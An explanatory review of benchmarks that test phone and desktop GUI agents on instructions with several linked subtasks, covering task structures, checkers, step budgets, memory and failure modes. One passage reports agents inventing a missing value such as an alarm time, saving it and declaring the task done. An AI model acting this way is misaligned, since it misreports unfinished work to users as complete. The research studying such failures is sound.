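# Testing phone and desktop agents on instructions with several linked parts

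## What a composed task is and how an agent is tested on it

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent is an AI system that operates a phone or computer through its screen, by tapping, clicking, scrolling and typing. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out in the same apps a person would use. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. Each task has a starting situation and a way to check whether the agent carried out the instruction.

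A composed task is an instruction that contains two or more jobs, unlike an instruction that asks for a single thing, such as turning on WiFi. The jobs may be unrelated, or the agent may need something it found in the first job to do the second correctly. Researchers study composed tasks separately because an agent that can do each job alone does not always complete the whole task. The *MobileWeave* paper (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating training tasks for phone agents, calls composition a skill in its own right.

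### The agent and the test loop

An agent works in a loop, which *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes for a desktop benchmark of 369 tasks. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, sometimes with the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels on the screen. It responds with an action, such as a click at (300, 540) or a key combination. The computer executes the action and returns a new screenshot. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or reaches a maximum number of steps.

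Agents work the same way on phones. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. The agent sees a screenshot and a tree of screen elements, and it can tap, swipe, type and press the home and back buttons. One pass through this loop of observing and acting is a step, and the whole run, from the instruction to the end, is an episode.

An agent's step budget is the largest number of steps it may take on a task, and benchmarks set it differently. Rawles and colleagues typically allow twice the steps that human annotators needed. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, allows three times the ideal number. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) give each task in *MobileGym*, a simulated phone that runs in a web browser, a budget of 15, 30, 45 or 60 steps, after checking by hand that it comfortably exceeds the shortest solution. An agent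 that opens the wrong app, notices and goes back may run out of steps under a tight budget but finish under a loose one. Composed tasks create more chances for such mistakes, so success rates from benchmarks with different budgets are hard to compare.

Before each episode, a script puts the device into a known state. OSWorld's scripts restore a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from a saved snapshot, then open the files and programs the task needs. After the episode, a checker, which is a program or a judge, decides whether the agent did the task. AndroidWorld's checkers mostly read the phone's settings, files and app databases. For an instruction to send a text message, the checker looks in the messaging database for a message with the right phone number and the right words, regardless of the steps the agent took.

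When a program cannot read an app's state, some benchmarks use an AI model to judge from screenshots whether the agent completed the task. This is less reliable. Wu and colleagues audited such judges and found that 10.2% of their judgments were wrong.

The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completed according to the checker. For composed tasks, whole-task success counts a task only if the agent completed every subtask, while subtask success gives partial credit. One AndroidWorld task is to turn on WiFi and open a named app. Its score is the average of two checks, so an agent that only turns on WiFi gets half a point. MobileGym reports whole-task and subtask success separately, as a success rate and a progress rate. *MobileBench-OL* counts a task as successful only if the agent also declares that it has finished.

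A success rate depends on the checker as well as the agent. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 episodes that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the episodes, the checker rejected a result that met the instruction, and in 4.7% the task was impossible as it stood. They reviewed only recorded failures, so their audit does not estimate how often checkers pass work they should have failed.

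An agent's score also depends on chance. AndroidWorld fills in details such as names and dates at random, and when Rawles and colleagues ran one agent with three different random draws, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. A gap of a few points between two agents, each run once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Replaying recorded steps and running live

Offline evaluation tests an agent without a running device. Researchers record a person doing the task, show the agent each recorded screen in turn, and compare the agent's next action with the person's. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) counts a click as correct if it lands inside the box of the element the person clicked, typed text if it matches the recorded text, and a scroll if it goes in the recorded direction. In online evaluation, the agent runs on a working device, and its own actions determine the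 next screen.

Most tasks have more than one solution, but replay accepts only the recorded one. A user can turn on WiFi from the Settings app or from the panel that slides down from the top of the screen, and a recording contains only one of these routes. Xie et al. and Rawles et al. both gave this as a reason for building live environments. The problem is worse for composed tasks, because independent subtasks can be done in either order and an agent that starts with a different subtask from the recording fails from the first step. Replay also conceals the effects of a mistake. An agent that opens the wrong conversation still gets the next screen from the recording, which shows the right conversation.

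*UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently scored higher in live tests than on replay, where a single mismatched step fails the whole task. Replay is still of some use. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes an offline test that accepts several correct actions at a step, and its step scores correlated clearly with live success when agents had a budget of 15 steps. An agent with so few steps has little room to recover from errors, so the outcome depends mostly on its first choices. Many composed tasks need more than 15 steps, and live results are more reliable for those.

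Live tests run on physical phones or in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Researchers can reset an emulator and read its contents, which makes a test repeatable. But many commercial apps restrict logins on emulators, and the apps' content changes from week to week on any device.

### Atomic subtasks and composed tasks

Much of the vocabulary for composed tasks comes from UI-NEXUS, a phone benchmark that Guo, Miao and colleagues presented in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025). In UI-NEXUS, an atomic subtask consists of a command, its parameters, and the app it runs in. "Set an alarm for 7:00 in the Clock app" has the command "set an alarm", the parameter 7:00 and the app Clock. A composed task T is a pair (A, D), where A is the set of atomic subtasks and D is the set of dependencies between them. A dependency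 links one subtask to another that needs its result.

Guo and colleagues distinguish three structures, which one example in three versions can illustrate:

- Simple concatenation: "Set an alarm for 7:00 and turn on WiFi." Neither subtask needs anything from the other, so D is empty.
- Context transition: "Read the meeting time in Anna's message and set an alarm for it." The alarm subtask lacks its parameter until the agent has read the message.
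- Deep dive: "Work out from the group's messages when everyone is free, and set an alarm for that time." The alarm again lacks its parameter, but no message states the time, and the agent must derive it by comparing what each person wrote.

A deep dive is a special case of context transition in which the agent produces a piece of information rather than copying it, though some instructions are borderline.

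Benchmark designers decide which tasks count as atomic. UI-NEXUS treats "search tomorrow's weather in Chrome" as one atomic task, although the agent has to open the browser, tap the address bar, type and confirm. Another designer could split it into "open Chrome" and "search for tomorrow's weather". The same request would then be a composed task with a dependency, because the search needs an open browser.

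Other benchmarks define "atomic" differently. In MobileGym it means a single action, and Wu and colleagues label "Add 'Shape of You' to my Liked Songs in Spotify" as sequential, a chain of ordered subtasks. Under the UI-NEXUS definition the same task is atomic, because it is one command with one parameter in one app. Only 22 of MobileGym's 256 test tasks are labeled "atomic", a number that would presumably rise under the broader UI-NEXUS definition. MobileGym also uses "deep dive" differently, for tasks that drill down through several steps, whether or not the agent has to derive anything.

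He and colleagues use a definition closer to that of UI-NEXUS. Their atomic unit serves a single user goal, defined by the answer it returns or the effect it produces. This seems the more useful unit for studying composition, since researchers can give an agent each part as a separate instruction and compare its success on the parts with its success on the whole. But because definitions differ, researchers can learn little about composition by comparing a score on "atomic" tasks from one benchmark with a score on "composed" tasks from another unless they first check how each benchmark defines these terms.

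### Steps, apps and dependencies

Length and number of apps aren't enough to describe a composed task, because one subtask may depend on another. In the alarm example, the first two versions could easily take the same number of taps, but they differ in whether the second subtask needs the result of the first. All three versions use two apps. The first uses Clock and Settings, and the other two use a messaging app and Clock.

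Each property can also vary independently. *AgentProg* (2025) separates length from dependency in AW-Extend, a set of long phone tasks. Its iterative tasks grow from 3 subtasks to 10 and then 20, with only weak links between them, while its compositional tasks have strong dependencies across apps. An instruction to make 20 unrelated settings changes would be very long but contain no dependencies. Copying a phone number from one note into another is short and stays in one app, but it depends entirely on the number the agent read.

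The three properties also make a task harder in different ways. Extra steps give the agent more chances to make an error. If an agent got each step right with probability 0.98, independently and with no way to recover, it would finish 75% of 14-step tasks and 55% of 30-step tasks, regardless of how the subtasks were linked. Extra apps require the agent to leave one app, find the next and cope with an unfamiliar layout. A dependency requires the agent to retain a result after leaving the screen that showed it, and an error in the first subtask spoils the second even if the agent then performs every tap correctly.

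In practice the properties tend to rise together, which makes results hard to interpret. In *MAS-Bench* (2025), three experienced phone users did each of the 139 tasks as efficiently as they could, averaging 9.27 steps for tasks in one app and 17.66 for tasks across apps. An agent that does worse on the cross-app tasks may have trouble switching apps, or it may fail more often because those tasks have almost twice as many steps. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier classifications for mixing the number of apps with the number of subtasks, and MobileGym labels scope (the number of apps) and composition (how the subtasks fit together) separately. Labels alone do not isolate the effect of a dependency. Doing so would call for pairs of tasks that have similar steps and apps but differ in whether they contain the dependency.

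### Why the question arose, and what UI-NEXUS contains

Most earlier benchmarks used short tasks with a single purpose. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that tasks in the original OSWorld, a 2024 desktop benchmark, took a person a median of about two minutes, took agents about 30 steps and involved 1.35 apps on average. Agents have since become good at tasks of that size. The best model completed 12.24% of the original tasks in 2024, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition. On phones, the best result on AndroidWorld rose from 30.6% in 2024 to 90.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, in a comparison He and colleagues published in November 2026. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that when leading models score this close to the maximum, the overall score no longer separates a strong agent from a slightly better one. It also argues that existing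 phone benchmarks under-represent requests that combine several jobs or cross from one app to another.

Scores are much lower on longer, connected work. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, whose designers explicitly wanted the difficulty to come from interdependent steps rather than from combining unrelated subtasks. The drop can't be attributed to dependency alone, because the new tasks also take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, some change while the agent is working, and some require it to ask the user for missing information.

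Before UI-NEXUS, Rawles and colleagues had already built some composed tasks by joining existing AndroidWorld tasks and their checkers, as in the WiFi instruction above. UI-NEXUS organises its tasks by the kind of link between their subtasks. Six researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Langboat Technology published it on 10 June 2025. It contains 100 task templates, each made up of an instruction and its set-up, and the shortest solution takes 14.05 steps on average.

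The templates cover 50 apps. Twenty are local utility apps whose contents researchers can fully control, such as the note-taking app Markor. The other 30 are online services in Chinese and English. In one example, the agent must look up a Starbucks Americano on two Chinese delivery apps, Meituan and Ele.me, and order it on the cheaper one, stopping at the confirmation page.

A subset of 50 tasks, UI-NEXUS-ANCHOR, runs on the 20 controllable apps in an emulator, and a configuration file sets the apps' starting contents. The tasks on online services run on physical phones, with accounts and settings that the researchers prepare by hand, and the services keep changing. Other researchers can therefore repeat the subset more exactly than the rest. Because the subset has only 50 tasks, each one changes the success rate by two percentage points, and by more when the results are split by structure.

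## Independent sequences

In a simple concatenation, also called an independent sequence, no subtask needs the result of another. An agent that can do each subtask separately may still fail the sequence, because the subtasks share one instruction, one history, one step budget and one device, and the agent has to keep track of its progress.

### From the first subtask to the last

For example, an agent might start on a phone's home screen with the instruction "Set an alarm for 7:00 and turn on WiFi". The agent opens the Clock app, goes to the alarm page, adds an alarm, sets the time and saves it. It must then recognise that it has completed only the first part of the instruction. It returns to the home screen, opens Settings, finds the network page and turns on the WiFi switch. Finally, it must recognise that nothing is left to do and declare the task complete.

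The agent avoids some of this work when researchers give it the two subtasks separately. Each run starts from a prepared screen, and the agent only has to stop once it has set the alarm. In the composed task, it has to continue to the other subtask instead. The Clock app looks the same in both cases, so the agent can only tell what to do next from the instruction and its memory of what it has done.

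Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, give a formula for the length of such tasks. If subtask i takes at least Hᵢ actions on its own, then k independent subtasks together take at least

H = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ + ε(k)

actions, where ε(k) is zero or more. This last term covers switching between subtasks, keeping track of them, and checking that work on one has not disturbed another. In one of their examples, a simulated robot stacks cubes and then has to check whether it knocked a cylinder out of place. On the phone, suppose the alarm takes six actions and WiFi takes four. Returning to the home screen in between adds one, for a total of 11. The overhead is small, but the agent has to choose the right moment for it. If it leaves the Clock app before saving, it loses the alarm.

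### How sharing leads to failures

Guo and colleagues examined failed runs by five phone agents from 2024 and early 2025. Three of them (M3A, Mobile-Agent-v2 and Mobile-Agent-E) used the general-purpose model GPT-4o inside a program that organised its planning and actions. The other two, OS-Atlas-7B-Pro and UI-TARS-7B-SFT, were smaller models trained to operate screens. Guo and colleagues describe and illustrate kinds of failure but don't report how often each occurred.

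A longer instruction gives an agent more requirements to keep track of. Guo and colleagues call it attention drift when an agent neglects a requirement or a whole subtask. In one example, the user wants the agent to find the Oriental Pearl Tower in a map app, save the address, start navigation, and then set the phone's sound mode to ring. An agent may find the tower and start navigation without saving the address. They also describe context confusion, in which an agent working in one app tries to do what the user wanted in another, for example by looking for a WiFi switch inside the Clock app.

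Every action in one subtask adds to the history that the agent brings to the next, and the agents differed in how much of it they kept. OS-Atlas had no memory, UI-TARS received the last five screenshots, and Mobile-Agent-v2 took notes at every step. UI-TARS frequently left subtasks unfinished, a failure called under-execution. It took a few actions in one subtask, switched to another, and went back and forth without completing either. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its short memory and its poor ability to recognize when it had completed something.

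OS-Atlas tended to do too much, a failure called over-execution. Asked to turn on Bluetooth, it might tap the switch repeatedly, turning Bluetooth on and off again. If Bluetooth was off at the start, an even number of taps leaves it off. A single instruction to turn on a setting is enough to trigger this failure, but it does more damage in a composed task, because an agent that keeps tapping the first switch never reaches the second subtask.

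*AgentProg* tested M3A, UI-TARS and Mobile-Agent-v3 on its 19 long phone tasks and also found that they were poor at planning the whole task and tracking their progress. Some of those tasks contain strong dependencies, so the finding is not only about independent sequences.

The agent begins each new subtask on the screen where it finished the last one. Some agents were designed mainly for work within a single app and had trouble leaving it. Mobile-Agent-v2's action for opening an app by name worked only if the name was visible on the current screen. After finishing in one app, the agent sometimes repeated this action without first returning to the home screen, where Guo and colleagues had placed every required app.

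Subtasks that need no information from each other can still cause each other to fail, because they share one step limit. UI-NEXUS allows about twice as many steps as the shortest solution that human annotators found for the whole task, so an 11-step alarm and WiFi task would have a limit of about 22. If the agent used 19 steps on the alarm, it would have three left, too few to return to the home screen and turn on WiFi.

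The agents also differed in how their runs ended. On the 50 tasks of UI-NEXUS-ANCHOR, which include all three structures, the small models UI-TARS and OS-Atlas ran out of steps on 84% and 72% of tasks, respectively. M3A ran out on only 16%, but it stopped before meeting all the requirements on another 34%. The out-of-steps rates may include some completed work, because a run also counts as out of steps if the agent does everything but never signals that it has finished.

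In a subset that Guo and colleagues analysed separately, M3A completed 55% of the independent sequences, the most of the five agents. Four of the five did better when they received the same subtasks one at a time.

### CompWoB, a web test from 2023

Two years before UI-NEXUS, *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, a benchmark of 50 web tasks. Each combines two to eight simple tasks from MiniWoB, an older collection of small simulated web pages on which an agent might tick checkboxes, enter a password or close a dialog. Phrases such as "and then" link the instructions.

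Most of the parts came from an "easy" group, which earlier agents had completed at least 80% of the time on average, so a failure on the composed task would be more likely to come from the combination. Composed tasks took 7.2 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for MiniWoB, and the average instruction grew from 8.5 to 37.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The agents read the page's HTML and did not look at screenshots, so they were not GUI agents in the usual sense.

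CompWoB divides its tasks into five groups. The last column gives the success rate of RCI running on GPT-4. RCI is an agent that criticises and revises its own plan before acting.

| Group | Number of tasks | What each task joins | RCI with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 20 | Two easy tasks | 71.5% |
| Three-way | 10 | Three easy tasks | 57.0% |
| n-way | 5 | Four to eight easy tasks | 58.4% |
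| Transition | 5 | Tasks with a change of page, such as from a login form to an inbox | 11.6% |
| Easy-medium | 10 | An easy task and a harder one | 45.0% |

Not all of these sequences are purely independent. When a task combines a login with an email, the email doesn't use any information from the login, but the checker still fails the whole episode if the login failed, even if the agent wrote the email correctly.

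Furuta and colleagues compared two kinds of agents, running 100 episodes per task. Prompted agents used a general-purpose language model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuned agents used smaller models trained on demonstrations. Both kinds had examples of only the single tasks, so the composed tasks were new to them.

Prompted agents averaged 94.0% success on the single tasks but 24.9% on the composed ones when they ran on GPT-3.5. Fine-tuned agents averaged 85.4% on the single tasks and 54.8% on the composed ones. The best was HTML-T5++, which Furuta and colleagues fine-tuned themselves and which fell from 95.2% to 61.5%. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a stronger general-purpose model, raised RCI's success on composed tasks from 28.7% to 56.0%.

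Prompted agents often skipped steps, much like the attention drift that Guo and colleagues later saw on phones. In one failed run, the agent was told to click button ONE, then button TWO, then select three items and submit, but its plan left out button ONE. Agents using GPT-4 and other stronger models skipped fewer steps, and more of their errors were small slips, such as writing "Submit" where the page had "submit".

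The group results suggest that the number of parts is only one source of difficulty. RCI with GPT-4 did about as well on tasks with four to eight parts as on tasks with three. It did far worse on tasks with a change of page, which resemble switching between apps on a phone. HTML-T5++ succeeded 69.8% of the time on those tasks, so they were not especially hard for every agent. The group had only five tasks, so either agent's result could change considerably with a different selection.

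Furuta and colleagues also changed the order in which the instruction stated the parts, but kept the order of execution the same. "Do A and then B" became "do B, after doing A". For example, given "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button", the agent has to click "yes" first. Average success fell from 24.9% to 18.0% for prompted agents and from 54.8% to 31.0% for fine-tuned ones. RCI with GPT-4 fell from 56.0% to 43.5%.

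The required actions were the same, so these losses came from how the agents read the instruction. Furuta and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to follow instructions from left to right because all their examples were ordered that way. A benchmark that always lists the parts in the order of execution may therefore overestimate how well agents would handle requests as people phrase them.

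### What has changed in agents since

Furuta and colleagues ran most of their experiments between July and September 2023. Their GPT-3.5 agents could take in about 4,000 tokens, including the instruction, the examples and the page. Even the agents Guo and colleagues tested in 2025 are now well behind the best. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that GPT-6.1 Sol completed 76.2% of the tasks in MobileGym and scored 85.3% on the benchmark's measure of partial progress. Many of these tasks have several parts. The figures don't isolate independent sequences, but an agent that regularly forgot half of its instruction could not have reached them.

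Smaller models still get stuck in loops. He and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,332 successful runs and tested it on MobileGym's 256 tasks. On about 95 of them, it repeated the same action at least three times in a row while the screen stayed unchanged. They then trained it on examples of breaking out of such loops, and the number fell to 75.

The strongest agents have more trouble with longer work. *OSWorld 2.0*, whose tasks contain many dependencies, found that leading desktop agents carried out individual actions well but dropped stated requirements and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent agents on sequences of two to four existing desktop tasks, which are closer to simple concatenation, and the best result was 31%.

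### Does concatenation only add length?

One objection to these tests is that they make short tasks artificially long by repeating them. *OSWorld 2.0* excluded such tasks. The tasks that a language model proposed for it had recurring problems, including shallow combinations of unrelated operations.

This view is reasonable because a designer can make a concatenation as hard as desired by adding more parts. Even an agent that keeps perfect track of its progress will sometimes fail a part, so its chance of completing them all falls with each one added. The result may then show little more than how often the agent succeeds on the single tasks. Users can also give unrelated jobs one at a time, or a program can split the instruction before passing it to the agent. Guo and colleagues built such a program, a scheduler called AGENT-NEXUS that gives a phone agent one subtask at a time.

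Concatenating tasks allows a controlled comparison. Siu and colleagues say they vary the structure of the work "while keeping the task ingredients fixed". If an agent can do A and B separately but fails at "A and B", the cause must be something that changed when the two were joined. This inference doesn't hold for a workflow written from scratch, because its individual parts may also be harder.

CompWoB provides evidence that combining tasks lowers success more than accumulated errors alone would. HTML-T5++ scored 100%, after rounding, on each of the easy single tasks in its reported results. If errors had merely accumulated, it would have completed close to 100% of the pairs of easy tasks, but it completed 73.9%.

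Some of the loss in this comparison may come from the unfamiliar page, though. Joining two tasks in CompWoB also put the contents of both on the same page, or in the same episode, and HTML-T5++ had trained only on the original tasks. Phone apps are a better test in this respect because the Clock app looks the same whether or not the instruction also mentions WiFi.

Further evidence comes from training. He et al. trained a model on single-goal phone tasks, then found 42 composed tasks that it failed even though it could reliably do every part. It succeeded in 9.2% of runs on these tasks. After further training on 200 composed tasks with independent goals, it succeeded in 40.8%. Out of 336 runs, the number of failed runs in which it left out a subtask dropped from 60 to 12, and the number in which it finished one subtask but never reached the next dropped from 126 to 86.

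Practice on independent sequences therefore seems to teach a skill that practice on single tasks does not. However, the 42 test tasks contained dependencies, so the experiment is more direct evidence that independent sequences are useful for training than that they are useful for testing. He and colleagues also did not check whether training on 200 extra single-goal tasks would have produced part of the gain.

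On balance, the objection is persuasive against using concatenation to estimate how much real work an agent can do, but much weaker against using it as a diagnostic test, as long as the researchers also test the agent on each part separately.

### What a score on independent sequences can show

A low score on the sequences is hard to interpret without scores on the separate parts. Guo and colleagues attribute a large proportion of failures to agents not knowing how to operate a particular app, which has nothing to do with composition. A researcher who sees only that an agent completed 40% of the sequences cannot tell whether it lost track of the instruction or, for example, could not find the alarm page.

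Even with those scores, whole-task success does not show how the agent lost track. An agent fails the task if it finishes two subtasks and forgets the third, or if it alternates among all three without finishing any. Results for each subtask would separate these two cases, but other differences require a record of the run. For example, if WiFi is off when the run ends, the agent may never have opened Settings, or it may have tapped the switch twice.

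A high score on independent sequences is good evidence that the agent can divide an instruction into parts, notice when each is finished and move on, at least for sequences of similar length and wording. It is weak evidence about tasks with dependencies, because the agent has to remember which subtasks it has finished but doesn't have to remember what it read along the way. In the experiment by He and colleagues, training on independent goals greatly reduced omitted subtasks, but the number of failed runs in which the model passed the wrong value from one subtask to another fell only from 38 to 33.

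## Tasks in which a later part needs an earlier result

In a context transition, such as "Read the meeting time in Anna's message and set an alarm for it", the agent must do everything an independent sequence requires and also carry the time from the messaging app to the Clock app.

### When one subtask depends on another

In Guo and colleagues' definition of this structure, if the pair (aᵢ, aⱼ) is in the dependency set D, then the input to subtask aⱼ is sᵢ′, the state of the whole device after the agent carries out aᵢ. This state includes which app is open and what the apps have stored.

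This formula doesn't separate context transitions from simple concatenations. When an agent does two subtasks in a row on one phone, the second always starts from the state the first left behind. In "Set an alarm for 7:00 and turn on WiFi", the agent starts on the WiFi with the Clock app open and a new alarm saved, although turning on WiFi doesn't need an alarm. Guo and colleagues worded the idea better in their prompt asking language models to propose more tasks, where the output of aᵢ "is used as input" to aⱼ. But this wording doesn't specify what counts as an output.

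A more precise test is to keep the instruction fixed, change the outcome of the first subtask, and check whether the correct way to do the second changes too. If the time in Anna's message changes from 3:00 to 4:30, the agent should set the alarm for 4:30 instead of 3:00. But the correct way to switch the WiFi is the same whether the alarm is set for 7:00, for 8:00 or not at all. In symbols, let Cⱼ(o) be the set of correct ways to do aⱼ when aᵢ had the outcome o. Then aⱼ depends on aᵢ if Cⱼ(o) ≠ Cⱼ(o′) for some possible outcomes o and o′.

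Some cases barely pass this test. Take "Create a folder called Trip and move the beach photo into it". Creating the folder has the same result whenever it succeeds, so the agent then moves the photo in the same way. The second subtask changes only if there is no folder, because the agent can't move the photo into it. It seems right to call this a dependency, since the second subtask fails without the first. But the agent only has to do the subtasks in the right order, whereas with Anna's message it has to carry information from one subtask to the other.

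Instructions with an "if" in them also pass the test, because an earlier outcome decides whether a later subtask should happen at all.

### Three carriers for a result

A result can reach the next subtask in three ways, and each tests something different about the agent.

The first way to carry a result to a later subtask is through a change on the device, such as a saved file, a new calendar event or a changed setting. The device keeps the result, so the agent can look at it again. These tasks test whether the agent finished the first subtask and whether it can find the result afterwards. An agent can easily misjudge whether it has finished. *From Interaction to Capability* (Chen, Li and Qin, 2026), a paper on memory for phone agents, distinguishes three situations that an agent can confuse: text in a form is a draft, a tap on Save is an attempt, and only a confirmation from the app is evidence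 of a saved result.

The agent may also have to carry an earlier result in its own memory. For example, it may need to pick out the right price, code or time on one screen, remember it after that screen has gone, and enter it in the right field on another. Chen, Li and Qin classified the 117 screen-only tasks in MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, and found that 52 require the agent to obtain a value and use it in a later operation. They also tracked how long such values stayed in view. Ten decisions later, only 57.6% were still in the text of the current screen or in the recent text.

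Finally, the agent can move a value with the clipboard or a message. It might copy a meeting link and paste it into the calendar, or share an address from a map app to a chat. The language model doesn't have to reproduce the value, which helps with long text. These tasks test whether the agent selects the right text and pastes it before copying something else.

Many instructions let the agent choose how to carry an earlier result forward. With Anna's message, the agent could write the time in its reasoning, copy it, or return to the message after reaching the alarm page. All three produce the same alarm, so a checker that reads only the saved alarm can show that the agent set the right time, but not whether it remembered that time. Returning to the message also takes extra steps, so a tight step limit penalises agents that do this instead of remembering the time.

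Benchmark designers who want to study memory therefore have to block the other ways an agent can carry a result forward. *MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in some of its tasks. In one, the agent has to read ten Amazon customer reviews of a pressure cooker and type their full text into a note-taking app, and the instruction forbids using the copy function. Few users would want this done without copying, but the restriction isolates memory. The survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) notes that benchmarks for GUI agents differ in what the agent's memory must preserve, from a temporary screen state to the outcome of an action.

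### Remembering across screens and apps

Agents forget values partly because high-resolution screenshots take up many tokens, so most agents drop older ones and keep a short text record instead. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *STAMP* that any detail missing from this record is permanently lost. For example, the entry "opened Anna's message" records the action but not the meeting time given in the message. They trained a phone agent to write down such details before the screenshot is dropped. They used simulated apps in which they controlled what the agent had to remember, when it appeared and when the agent would need it.

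MemGUI-Bench, published in February 2026, is the most direct test of this ability. It has 128 phone tasks in 26 apps. Of these, 115 require the agent to remember information, and the other 13 are standard tasks for comparison. The shortest solutions average 36.2 steps, and 100 tasks involve moving between apps. In one four-app task, the agent takes apartment details from a listings app, looks up company addresses, finds the commute times in a transit app and records an analysis in a note. Many tasks also involve calculations or comparisons, so they are deep dives as well as memory tests.

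Liu and colleagues tested 11 agents. The best, M3A, completed 32.8% of the tasks on its first attempt, and Agent-S2 completed 27.3%. Both ran on the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The four smaller models trained to operate screens completed between 0% and 6.2%. An AI judge decided which runs had succeeded. On 256 runs that people had also judged, about one in six of the runs it passed were failures, and it missed one in five of the real successes.

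Liu and colleagues also measured an information retention rate, the share of the required pieces of information that the agent recalled and used correctly. If an agent needs three news headlines and gets two right, it scores two thirds. The rate can show that an agent remembered some of the information even though it failed the task.

Removing the component that M3A uses to summarise each step cut its success on a sample of 40 tasks from 32.5% to 2.5%, and its retention rate from 35.1% to zero. Giving M3A its whole conversation history instead raised its success on the full benchmark from 32.8% to 51.6%. Both results show that M3A depends heavily on its record of the run. They are weaker evidence about the importance of remembered values, because the agent also uses that record to track which steps it has already taken, and without it would struggle even with a sequence whose parts don't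 depend on each other.

Liu and colleagues conclude that moving information between apps is the main bottleneck for memory. M3A completed 46.4% of the tasks that used one app, about 29% of those that used two or three, and 30% of those that used four. Agent-S2's success rate fell from 50% with one app to 10% with four.

Their list of tasks suggests another explanation. The 28 one-app tasks include all 13 standard tasks, which require no remembered information, whereas every task with two or more apps requires some. The one-app tasks also tend to be shorter. M3A's retention rate, which bears more directly on memory, was higher with two or more apps (35.9% to 43.8%) than with one (31.7%). Agent-S2's rate fell from 51.7% with one app to 33.3% with four, but only ten tasks use four apps. The evidence that switching between apps itself harms memory is therefore mixed.

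Wang, Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of memory, and they used newer models. They ran a set of MemGUI-Bench tasks in two versions, one in which they told the agent the information it would need and one in which it had to find and remember that information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70.4% of the tasks when given the information and 51.9% when it had to find and remember it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 37.0% to 22.2%, while GPT-5.4 rose slightly, from 30.8% to 33.3%.

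Most of the published rates correspond to whole numbers out of 27 tasks, so Claude's drop is about five tasks and Gemini's is four. Chance can move these rates by several points, as the rise for GPT-5.4 illustrates. The gap includes errors in finding and reading the information as well as in keeping it.

Smaller specialised models showed little or no gap. GUI-Owl-1.5, for example, completed 18.5% of the tasks in both versions. Memory limits success only once an agent can operate the apps well enough to finish a task. Until then, telling it the right value makes little difference, so the equal scores don't show that GUI-Owl-1.5 had a good memory.

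### When the agent invents the missing value

When information from an earlier subtask fails to come through, an agent may invent a value and carry on, as Guo and colleagues observed. In the example of Anna's message, the agent would reach the alarm page without knowing the meeting time, enter a plausible one such as 10:00, save the alarm and report that the task was done.

The Clock app accepts any time, so it won't prevent this mistake. The agent may tap all the correct buttons in the later steps. For a user, a wrong alarm could be worse than a skipped subtask, because a missing alarm is fairly easy to notice, while one set for the wrong time looks like finished work.

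A checker that looks only for a new alarm would pass an alarm set to an invented time, so it has to compare the alarm with the time in Anna's message. The value should also be hard to guess. An agent is more likely to guess 10:00 than 10:35, and changing the value between runs makes repeated lucky guesses less likely.

It isn't clear how common invented values are. Liu and colleagues examined 343 failed runs, excluding those that timed out, and attributed 58.9% of the failures, on average across agents, to what they call memory hallucination. But this category includes more than invented values. One of its three types concerns the agent's memory of the process, for which they propose better tracking of the goal.

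### How JarvisGUI links its tasks

MemGUI-Bench uses handwritten tasks. *JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) instead introduces a system that links tasks automatically. It covers Android phones and Windows and Ubuntu computers, and some of its tasks involve several devices.

Its building blocks are 118 single tasks. Formally, each is a tuple (I, O, D, Φ, P):

- I is a list of input slots, which are blanks for things the task needs, such as a file to copy.
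- O is a list of output slots for the things it produces.
- D is the instruction, with placeholders where the inputs go. (In UI-NEXUS, D stands for the dependency set.)
- Φ is a set of checkers, each of which returns 1 or 0 for the final state of the device.
- P is the platform on which the task runs.

Every slot has a type, such as "PDF file" or "spreadsheet". An output may feed an input only if the output's type matches the input's type or is a subtype of it (τ_out ⪯ τ_in). A task that produces a spreadsheet can therefore feed a task that accepts any ordinary file. The reverse isn't allowed, because an ordinary file might not be a spreadsheet.

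To build a composite task, the software picks a single task at random and looks for another that can supply one of its open inputs or use one of its available outputs. It links the two and repeats this until the composite reaches a maximum size or nothing else fits. If two linked tasks run on different platforms, it inserts a file transfer between them. The result is a graph in which every arrow is an explicit dependency.

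When the software links two tasks, it passes a value from the first to the second, usually the location of a file. In one example, the agent has to brighten a picture and then set it as the desktop wallpaper. The first subtask outputs the location of the brightened picture, and the software puts that location into the instruction for the wallpaper subtask. It can also put the location into the checker, so that it checks the right file.

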